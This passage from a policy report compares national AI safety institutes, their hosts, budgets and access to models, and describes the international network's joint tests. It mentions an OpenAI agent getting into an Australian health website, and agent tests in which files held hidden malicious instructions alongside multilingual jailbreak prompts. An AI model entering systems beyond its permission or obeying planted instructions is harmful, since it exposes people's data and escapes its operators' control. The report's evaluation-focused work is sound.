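Canada relies partly on its allies. On 13 October 2026, during a visit to London, Solomon renewed Canada's partnership with Britain on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The original 2024 agreement included sharing computing power for safety research. A partner with better access to new models can help a small institute learn about them, but only as far as the partner's own agreements with developers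 allow.

### The six questions in December 2026

| Question | Singapore | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a statutory basis? | No. IMDA designated an existing university centre. | Partly. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for an institute, but the minister has wide freedom over its form. | No. It is part of a ministry. |
| Who appoints and removes its head? | Probably NTU, in agreement with the centre's funders. | The science ministry announced the first director, who has a three-year term. | The government. No law gives the head a fixed term. |
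| Who sets its budget, and for how long? | IMDA and the National Research Foundation, through a five-year grant that should end in autumn 2027. | The government, mainly through the science ministry and ETRI. | The federal government, which promised C$50 million in 2024, over five years by CFG's account. |
| Who decides what it publishes? | Researchers publish studies under their own names, and IMDA issues the official guidance. | Researchers publish studies under their own names. The ministry receives companies' safety reports. | Probably the researchers in CIFAR's stream, and the government for the projects it directs. |
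| Does it have a legal right to access models? | No. Anthropic gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. | Not directly. The largest developers must report to the minister, who can share the reports. | No. It relies on cooperation from developers and allies. |
| Does its host also promote the AI industry? | Yes. The centre supports companies, and IMDA develops the digital economy. | Yes. The science ministry promotes AI, and ETRI has helped develop a national model. | Yes. ISED is the industry ministry. |

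## What did countries do that joined the network without an institute?

France, Australia and Kenya helped found the network in November 2024 although none of them had a national safety institute. France grouped four existing public bodies under a new name about ten weeks later. Australia set up a small branch in its industry department a year after joining. Kenya does not seem to have founded anything comparable.

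### What the three had in November 2024

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the members as "technical organisations", which fitted France reasonably well. Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, were already evaluating AI models together. According to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, they planned to develop new tests, provide the infrastructure for them and run a recurring evaluation campaign. In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* ("For a French AI authority"), the think tank Institut Montaigne complained that France had fallen behind and asked for a national evaluation centre in 2024.

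Australia had officials working on AI safety but no government testing laboratory. Its industry department dealt with the network and watched for new risks, and outside researchers helped with the network's joint tests. In 2024 the government also announced an advisory body to develop mandatory rules for AI. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the government later dropped that body in favour of an institute.

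Kenya was furthest from the mission statement's description. It sent Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy for technology, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports. Thigo could speak for the government, but Kenya would need other people to test the models.

### France joins four bodies together

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, announced a new national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before Paris hosted the next AI summit. The government created no new legal structure for it, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). One purpose of the institute was to let France play a full part in the network.

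Indiplomacy (2025) reports that two government offices lead it. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and coordinates security policy across ministries. The Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is part of the economy ministry and supports French business. France 2030, the state's investment plan, also provides some support.

| Member | What it is | What it contributes |
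|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency | Knowledge of how attackers could exploit AI systems |
| Inria | The national computer science institute | Research, including new ways to test models |
| LNE | The national measurement and testing laboratory | Long experience of running evaluations |
| PEReN | A government team of data scientists | Technical analysis for the regulators of digital services |

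LNE (2025) says it has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language, process images or control robots. Few other countries had similar experience to build on. But most of those 15 years came before today's general-purpose models. Checking whether a robot recognises an obstacle teaches careful measurement, but it does little to prepare evaluators to find out whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent.

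Each of the two leaders can give orders to one of the four members. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, and PEReN is attached to the DGE. Inria and LNE are separate public bodies with their own management, so the leaders have to persuade or pay them. This makes the France 2030 money more important than it might look.

### Australia opens a branch of its industry department

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025), Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said it would be a "hub of AI safety expertise" for the government.

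Internal briefings released under freedom of information law describe a more modest institute. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), it is a branch of the department's technology policy division with four teams. One tracks new risks, one tests advanced models, and the other two advise public bodies and follow up on what regulators do about a risk. Officials expected the institute to begin operating in April 2026 and to have its own equipment for testing frontier models ready by the end of that month.

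The ministers had promised that the institute would be able to make sure AI companies obeyed Australian law, but three months later the department told them that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers.

The department received A$29.8 million for the first four years (press reports usually say A$29.9 million), then A$7.9 million a year. Funding over the first four years averages about A$7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of the A$120 million that Dudley-Nicholson gives for the UK institute. Canada's C$50 million over five years is much closer to Australia's funding. In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) questioned whether the money was enough and reported strong support for a larger budget among people at that year's national AI safety forum.

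Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led the air force's work on AI, became the institute's head. The government did not announce the appointment, and at a hearing in early 2026 David Pocock, an independent senator, asked Ayres why. Ayres also defended placing the institute in his department, saying that he trusted the department to give him "frank and fearless advice" and that Britain and Canada had put their institutes in ministries too. The comparison was fair when he made it, but Britain moved its institute to the Cabinet Office that July.

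Australia's AI Safety Institute gets much of its expertise from others. It works with the Gradient Institute, a research body, on what happens when many AI agents interact, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on making AI systems follow their users' values and goals. It also lists the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, as a technical partner. The institute has memorandums with some frontier developers, and Australia has taken part in joint tests of how agents leak data or commit fraud.

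### What the agreement with Britain added

On 25 May 2026 Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, signed a memorandum in Canberra. The two institutes agreed to share what they learn about frontier models, study new risks together and develop good practice for testing. They may also exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

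This gave a branch that had opened weeks earlier an easy way to learn from an institute with two and a half years of practice. An Australian tester who spent a few months in London would learn things that no published guide contains, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something. However, the British announcement did not mention access to unreleased models.

### The Medicare incident and the plan for a regulator

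In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The institute and other bodies did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email about the incident, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay shows that other officials did not yet think of the institute as somewhere to call first, even though passing on information about AI risks was one of its main tasks.

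The government responded on 10 November by announcing that it would legislate safety rules for frontier developers and create a separate regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. The institute would supply technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There is no draft law yet. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting the standards, and the government expects to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

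This would be the reverse of the EU's arrangement, in which one office both tests and enforces. But if the institute passes on whatever developers tell it, they will be no more open with it than with the regulator. To partly address this, a parliamentary committee has recommended barring regulators from using certain incident reports to penalise the companies that submitted them, though regulators could still investigate independently.

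The committee also wants more money for the institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee would place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", and let companies that train models abroad meet the requirements through other countries' safety institutes. The last idea suits Australia because its institute is a single branch, too small to inspect every American laboratory.

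### Has Kenya founded anything?

There is no known evidence that Kenya had founded a safety institute by December 2026, but a small unit in a ministry could go unnoticed abroad.

The nearest thing Kenya has to an institute is an AI centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT), which Thigo opened in December 2025. JKUAT (2026) describes it as Kenya's national AI hub, but its purpose is to build AI skills and capacity in Africa. In July 2026 it joined a UN-supported network of centres that aims to narrow the gap in AI capacity between countries. That gap may well be the more pressing problem for Kenya, but this work isn't model testing, and nothing suggests the centre has taken over Kenya's seat in the network of safety institutes.

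### India and China, outside the founding group

India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research institutes and companies join a central hub and take on projects. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* reports that participants in an earlier consultation had agreed that it should have no regulatory powers, unlike the EU's AI Office. Timing is the simplest explanation for India's absence from the founding group. India had not signed the Seoul Statement, and a month after the San Francisco meeting the government was still telling parliament about its consultation on what the institute should be, according to the record of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024). In March 2026 an official magazine, New India Samachar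 (2026), described the institute as operating, with tools and frameworks still in development.

China's body is harder to classify. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a coalition of universities, research institutes, think tanks and AI laboratories. MLex calls it "semi-governmental" in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit*. DigiChina treats it as the government's answer to the foreign institutes in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), while Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit experts in their title, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Both can be true, since a group of professors could hardly present itself abroad as China's counterpart against the government's wishes. DigiChina writes that the network left China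 out at the start, when the association did not yet exist. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expects a new international body, the WAIO, to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. The association was still active in July 2026, when it organised a workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

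### Does a federation cost less?

An institute made up of existing organisations costs less to start than a new agency. France could announce one soon after joining the network because it needed no new law, building or payroll, and the institute's four members already employed people who understood testing.

Using existing bodies may not reduce running costs. When an LNE engineer tests a language model instead of medical robots, LNE must either delay the robot tests or hire someone else. France funds the work through both the members' own budgets and France 2030, so the total is hard to separate from spending on everything else they do. Australia's example also weakens the cost argument, because a single branch with its own staff can be cheap too if the government keeps it small.

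The better argument for a federation is that it gives access to people a new institute could not hire. An experienced Inria researcher might never apply for a ministry job, but might gladly spend a third of the year examining a model for INESIA.

### Can it act as one?

INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so it cannot sign a contract with a developer. The UK institute isn't one either, but all its staff answer to the same directors and minister. A company that offered INESIA an unreleased model would have to settle which members could use it and whose rules protected the results. Japan's institute, which also relies on partner bodies, has complained that differing rules on information slow it down. INESIA may manage better because it has fewer members and the SGDSN is used to handling state secrets.

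A disagreement among INESIA's members would be harder to handle. If ANSSI concluded that a French company's new model could break into hospital networks, but Inria thought the test was badly designed, the SGDSN would probably want to warn the hospitals at once. The DGE might prefer to wait for a second test if the company were about to sign a large export contract. The director of a single institute could settle the matter, but the SGDSN and the DGE lead INESIA together, so they would have to agree or take the dispute to the prime minister.

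In February 2025 ANSSI published an analysis of the cyber risks of AI. Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority, the defence ministry's AI agency and 19 foreign partners co-signed it. This is some evidence that INESIA's members can agree on a text, but they signed as separate bodies, alongside two French bodies outside INESIA. Agreeing on general advice is also much easier than agreeing on a verdict about one company's product.

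The Indian and Chinese versions are looser still, and both involve companies. India invites them to take on projects, and China's association includes AI laboratories as members. A developer's knowledge is useful for designing tests, but outsiders have little reason to trust a group's favourable report on a model if the model's developer belongs to the group. France avoided this problem because all four French members are public bodies.

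### The six questions for France and Australia

Kenya has no institute to assess, and too little is public about how the Indian and Chinese bodies make decisions. The answers for the other two are as of December 2026.

| Question | France (INESIA) | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a statutory basis? | No. The government grouped existing bodies without creating a legal entity. | No. It is a branch of a department. |
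| Who appoints and removes its head? | The government, which appoints the heads of the two offices that lead it. | Probably the department, under the normal rules for public servants. |
| Who sets its budget, and for how long? | The state, through the members' budgets and France 2030. | The government, which has set aside A$29.8 million over four years and a smaller annual sum after that. |
| Who decides what it publishes? | Unclear for joint work. The members also publish under their own names. | Probably the department. Its National AI Centre is the main channel to industry and the public. |
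| Does it have a legal right to access models? | No. In the EU that right belongs to the Commission. | No. The law that ministers proposed in November 2026 would make developers accept independent evaluation. |
| Does its host also promote the AI industry? | Partly. The DGE supports French business, while the SGDSN deals with security. | Yes. The department is responsible for industry, and the National AI Centre encourages companies to adopt AI. |

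## Can institutes with such different hosts work together?

They can, as long as the work is about how to test models. Between 2024 and 2026, a regulator, a university centre, a standards agency and several ministries ran three joint tests and agreed guidance on method. But there is no public sign that they routinely use the network to share confidential findings about unreleased models.

### A forum without binding duties

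The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US center as chair. AI developers, academics and scientists from governments outside the network also attended, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They discussed how to test models, assess risks and deal with synthetic content, such as faked images.

In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the members named four areas of work:

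- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing, possibly including joint tests
- guidance, for instance on how to interpret test results
- inclusion, which means sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development

In each area the members only "plan" to act "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can share nothing without breaking a promise.

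Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, but the pledges did not give the network a budget. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) called the network "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity" in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions.

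### Who does the secretariat work?

The UK institute does most of the work of coordinating the network, as far as outsiders can tell. The network has announced no separate secretariat, although several researchers had proposed one.

*Safer together*, an article based on a report by the think tank The Future Society, compared three models. A secretariat that rotated among members would spread influence but lose experience at each handover. A permanent secretariat in a single country would be more stable, but other members might think it biased. An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD would bring credibility and established funding, but could be slow and focus less on frontier models. Adan and colleagues suggested a mixture, with permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats.

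In practice one country has led at a time. The US center's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left after President Trump took office, and the chair stayed empty for months. In July 2025, members meeting in Vancouver elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK institute, to become chair in November, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

By December Ilott's institute had an interim director, and the British government announced that the "Network Coordinator" would be the UK rather than a named person. The UK institute then took on the job of turning the members' discussions into written guidance during 2026. Other members host meetings and lead parts of the joint tests.

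### The 2024 test: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. At least two of these were too easy to separate the best models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams accepted this because they wanted to test their own methods.

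On school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick the final answer out of the text. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

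The second benchmark tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The US score was 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the American team had spent longer improving its instructions and had told the model to reason step by step, while the other two had used basic instructions. The American score is therefore a better guide to what the model can do, while the other scores are a better guide to what a casual user would get.

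Only the US center ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage.

### The 2025 language test: when the grader is wrong

The members presented the second test in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the larger part, which examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The teams tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more downloadable models, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

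*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, without revealing which was which. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, though, they did worse in English than in some other languages.

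A third model, the "judge", graded every answer, and people who knew the language then checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often the judge had passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The judge accepted an answer that advised caution but explained what the test would need, and the human grader disagreed.

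Translation caused subtler errors. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would not have been an infringement there. The results also came from a single run per language, and most languages had few human graders.

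Britain led a smaller part of the test, on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and on a French benchmark, with translations from Japan and South Korea. All the teams agreed their prompts in advance and used the same British software, Inspect. This avoided much of the checking that the first test had needed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

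### The 2025 agent test: unsafe or just incompetent?

The third test, published in July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped). Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were vague enough that an agent could mistakenly send private data to the wrong person.

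The two agents, which the organisers did not name, passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take this as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by not managing to use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution.

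Hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, so the agents looked safer in Farsi. But Canada's team found that the agents were simply worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved.

The two judge models' verdicts differed from those of human graders on about 23% and 28% of the agents' actions. Part of the increase since the previous test may be due to a better procedure, in which the organisers kept the models' verdicts off the graders' main sheet to avoid influencing the graders.

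The UK institute led the hacking part. With the EU's AI Office and Australia, it ran two downloadable models, E and F, on Cybench and a second benchmark of 79 tasks, varying one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes.

Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, they told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which ruined four out of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 13% of model E's failures and 40% of model F's.

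The published report also contradicts itself about which model got worse when the testers made its answers more random. Its statistical analysis shows that it was model E, but its list of key findings names model F. The charts support the analysis, but the short official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the error, so anyone relying on it would adjust the wrong model.

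The United States helped lead the first test and commented on the hacking part of the second, but did not take part in the third. The other members still used code from the US center to run the Cybench tasks.

### Why did the network drop "safety" from its name?

The members confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in San Diego in early December 2025. The British government announced it on 9 December, though some accounts date the change to February 2026, when the members published a paper under that name. The official reason, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of evaluation keep pace with AI.

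THE AI's report from July, however, suggests that the US wanted to replace "safety" in the name with "standards", and the UK with "security", to match the new names of their own bodies. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. The final name contains none of the three words, so it was probably a compromise.

The American and British accounts of the network's purpose also differ. The British announcement is mostly about public trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US center's aims in the network are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims follow from the mandate the center received in June 2025.

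The more charitable reading is that the new name describes the work better. Even in 2024, the testers wrote that they were exploring methods rather than trying to produce findings about safety.

But the members' ambitions have also narrowed. In San Francisco they agreed on six qualities that every risk assessment should have, such as being transparent and reproducible. By 2026 they could not agree on whether an evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could cause harm. In 2024 they also planned to develop shared ways of interpreting test results, but their first guidance document does not cover interpretation.

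### What the members have agreed on paper

UK AISI's February 2026 paper, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, came out of the San Diego meeting, which the US center hosted. It contains eight points of agreement, several of which address problems from the joint tests. According to the paper, evaluators should decide in advance what they want to learn and whether they are measuring a model's best or everyday performance. They should read transcripts to catch faults, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are and consider other languages. They should also report each evaluation separately and put the main findings in plain words.

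The members left five questions open. Besides the one about theories of harm, they asked what to prioritise when money is short, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

The first best-practice document followed in the summer, when the members met in Seoul. Australia published it on 24 July, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The members wrote it for outside evaluators, such as private testing firms, and based it partly on a draft guide by NIST.

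*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends grading every model by the same rules, but allows different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out what each can do. This resolves the disagreement over the 2024 reading test. The paper also advises evaluators who use a judge model to check a sample of its grades against human ones, and to ask whether a benchmark has become too easy and whether a model might have seen the questions in training.

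The document covers only automated tests that others have already designed. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they could not do before. Safety institutes need those methods most when they look for serious dangers. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

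Some members have published their own answers to the open questions. France's INESIA advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and to try a quick version first. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, and withhold only sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or techniques that defeat a model's safeguards.

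### What the hosts prevent

Anyone could download every model the network has named in its joint tests, so the members did not need the developer's permission, a security clearance or a promise of secrecy, all of which they would need to test an unreleased model.

A voluntary access agreement can limit who sees the test results. The UK institute might find that an unreleased model can write working attacks on power stations, but be unable to tell Japan without the developer's consent. Adan and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to sign such agreements if they expect the results to be shared with other institutes. Institutes with the best access to models therefore risk losing the most access by sharing results.

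Security rules are a separate obstacle. Adan and colleagues suggest that only institutes with secure facilities, in countries that already exchange intelligence, should share methods for testing national security risks. Four of the network's members, the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Singapore's university centre would have trouble joining such a group, although it has led more of the network's testing than most members. Being in an allied country may not be enough either, because academics funded by Canada's institute through CIFAR might not have security clearance.

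The EU's AI Office raises a different problem, because it can fine the companies whose models the others test. In 2024, CSIS saw the office's membership in the network as an advantage for the US, which would have a chance to influence the thinking behind rules that the office was drawing up and that would apply mostly to American developers. A developer could see that membership as a threat. If the UK institute told the network that a company's safeguards had failed, and the AI Office formally demanded documents from the company the next week, the company would probably be less open with the British testers next time.

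So far this is only a worry. The AI Office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and the other members worked with it without any reported trouble. But it had no enforcement powers over these models until August 2026, so the network has barely begun to work with it as an active regulator.

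### What should Britain and the US share?

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the two institutes should share. Thurnherr argues that both have an interest in sharing because common methods spare their companies conflicting demands and give developers less reason to move to countries with laxer rules. Thurnherr adds that openness builds trust and that better-informed partners can take on some of the research.

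The risks of sharing are that companies stop cooperating and secrets leak. Safety research can also be risky to share, because a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities also works for someone who wants to use them.

Thurnherr would therefore ask whether any useful piece of information could contain a company's secrets, and whether leaking it could help others build more powerful AI or endanger national security. The institutes should share it if both answers are no and withhold it from the network if either is yes. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

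| Category | Examples | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on how to run an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyber-attacks on developers | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

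But the last category contains what smaller members need most. A country that learns of a dangerous ability only after release has lost its chance to prepare. Thurnherr answers that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and that a company which loses trust in the UK institute may stop showing it models at all, leaving everyone outside the company without a warning. This is a good reason not to send full results to ten members, but a weaker reason not to send a short warning that leaves out how the testers got the model to misbehave.

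The network's public work fits the first category almost exactly. Its members have shared software, compared methods and agreed standards, while more sensitive exchanges seem to happen between pairs of governments, if at all. Even a close alliance does not guarantee access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to hold back new models from Britain's testers.

Thurnherr expected the categories to need revision if institutes gained the power to compel companies to share information. The European Commission now has that power, so it has to decide what to pass on, as the British and American institutes do.

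## How far does the host decide what an institute can do and say?

The host strongly influences what kind of work an institute does, but the institute's funding and ability to publish depend mostly on political leaders. Access to models depends most on the United States, where the leading developers have their headquarters.

The table compares the seven founding bodies in December 2026.

| Institute (host) | Statutory basis? | Who picks the head? | Who sets the budget? | Who decides what it publishes? | Legal right to access models? | Does the host promote AI? |
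|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (Cabinet Office) | No | Government; no fixed term | Ministers, for several years | The institute for research, ministers for tests of particular models | No | Yes |
| US (NIST) | No | Administration; no fixed term | Congress, yearly | NIST formally, the White House reportedly | No | Yes |
| Japan (IPA) | No | Probably the IPA's head; no fixed term | Government, recently through a one-year supplement | Probably the director, with ministries on the steering committee | No | Yes |
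| EU (European Commission) | Largely | Commission; no fixed term | Commission, within the EU's yearly budget | Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore (Nanyang Technological University) | No | Probably the university and its funders | Two public bodies, by five-year grant | Researchers for studies, IMDA for guidance | No | Yes |
| South Korea (ETRI) | Partly | Science ministry; three-year term | Government, mainly through the ministry and ETRI | Researchers for studies | Not directly | Yes |
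| Canada (ISED) | No | Government; no fixed term | Government, reportedly for five years | Probably researchers or the government, depending on the project | No | Yes |

The hosts differ much more than the institutes' formal rules do. Five of the seven institutes have no statutory basis, only the EU's has a clear right to examine models, and every host promotes the AI industry. Because the rules are so similar, they cannot explain why the institutes behave so differently.

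### Two institutes that started alike

The British and American institutes are the best test of the host's influence because they started in similar positions. Both governments announced their institutes in autumn 2023 without passing a law, and put them in departments responsible for economic growth. Britain's department, DSIT, still listed growth first among its aims in an annual report published eight days before Burnham abolished the department (DSIT, 2026). In 2025 ministers in both countries dropped "safety" from their institute's name. The American institute's main role stayed roughly the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

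By 2026 the UK and US institutes had become less alike. The UK institute had far more money and staff. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos within a week, while White House officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing its assessments.

The UK institute and the US center probably differed less in how much testing they did than in who saw the results and whether anyone acted on them. DSIT wrote that the UK institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. These figures count different things, since one model can go through several evaluations, but the US center was clearly active.

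NIST cannot by itself explain the change in publication, because it hosted the center both before and after the reported order. Britain's institute kept publishing after it changed hosts in July 2026, though four months is a short time to judge by. Canada's institute sits in a ministry that promotes industry, as Britain's did until July, but has a fraction of the British institute's funding, which also suggests that the type of host matters less than it seems.

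### Money, staff, politics or geography?

Money pays for testers, computing power and time to look for flaws. Funding probably helps explain why developers, in their safety reports, credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities but do not mention the US center. But it does not explain the halt in publishing, because withholding a finished report saves almost no money.

Good staff attract developers to an institute. Some developers told CFG in 2024 that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but within three months of naming its leaders, the institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. The US center also has respected specialists, but their skill did not get the center's head into the most important talks on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

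Political backing explains more than the host does, partly because it also brings money and staff. Three British prime ministers from two parties have supported the institute. A British government with a majority can fund a body for years ahead, while the US center has to wait for Congress every year. The June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In the US, the president who founded the center was succeeded by one whose advisers disagreed about model testing. Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks and other White House advisers feared that overzealous testing, whoever did it, would slow the release of models.

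The UK institute did well even though its host ministry, DSIT, was troubled. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, listed low morale and "perpetual restructuring" among DSIT's problems. Support from Downing Street seems to have mattered more than the ministry's condition.

Geography matters most for access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as home to no major AI developer. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. British officials can therefore publish an embarrassing result about Claude or ChatGPT without harming a national champion, whereas American officials would harm a company that their president wants to beat its Chinese rivals.

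A foreign institute can still get early access to American models. Britain's institute seems to receive unreleased models more regularly than those in Japan, Canada and Singapore, which also depend on American developers. This is probably because of its money, staff and political support. Even so, it did not get Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It had moved to the Cabinet Office, a more powerful host, weeks earlier, but that was little help when the White House wanted American testers to go first.

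These explanations cannot be separated cleanly, because Britain and the United States differ in all four respects and seven institutes are too few for a statistical test. Political backing seems to explain most of the gap in money and publication, but that is a judgement based on the order of events.

### How the host's existing work shapes the mandate

A new institute tends to start with work its host already does well. The US center adopted NIST's practice of publishing drafts for comment, Japan's institute wrote guides for companies, and the European Commission made testing part of enforcing the law.

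The host only partly explains what an institute can do and say, because governments choose hosts to suit the work they want. Japan's institute had said explicitly that it would not do research and development, according to Araujo and colleagues, so an agency that certifies products and writes skill standards was a sensible host.

The EU provides better evidence of the host's own influence. The Commission had its regulator, the AI Office, also serve as a safety institute. The office continued to enforce the law, and its tests became a way to check whether developers were obeying it.

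Britain's ministry had no established role in testing AI. Officials wanted the institute to work like what CFG calls a "startup within government", so its founders could organise it around testing from the beginning. An institute can also go beyond its host's usual work. The US center ran dozens of evaluations inside an agency better known for measurement and standards.

A host can also narrow the mandate without a minister's order. NIST held its first workshop on the US institute in November 2023. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, recalls asking that every working group consider civil society's concerns, such as discrimination. The organisers did not take this up, and a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Oduro sees this as an early sign of the change that Lutnick made official in 2025. Oduro took part in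 the dispute and gives one side of it, but the account suggests that the narrowing began under Biden.

### What a government can do without a law

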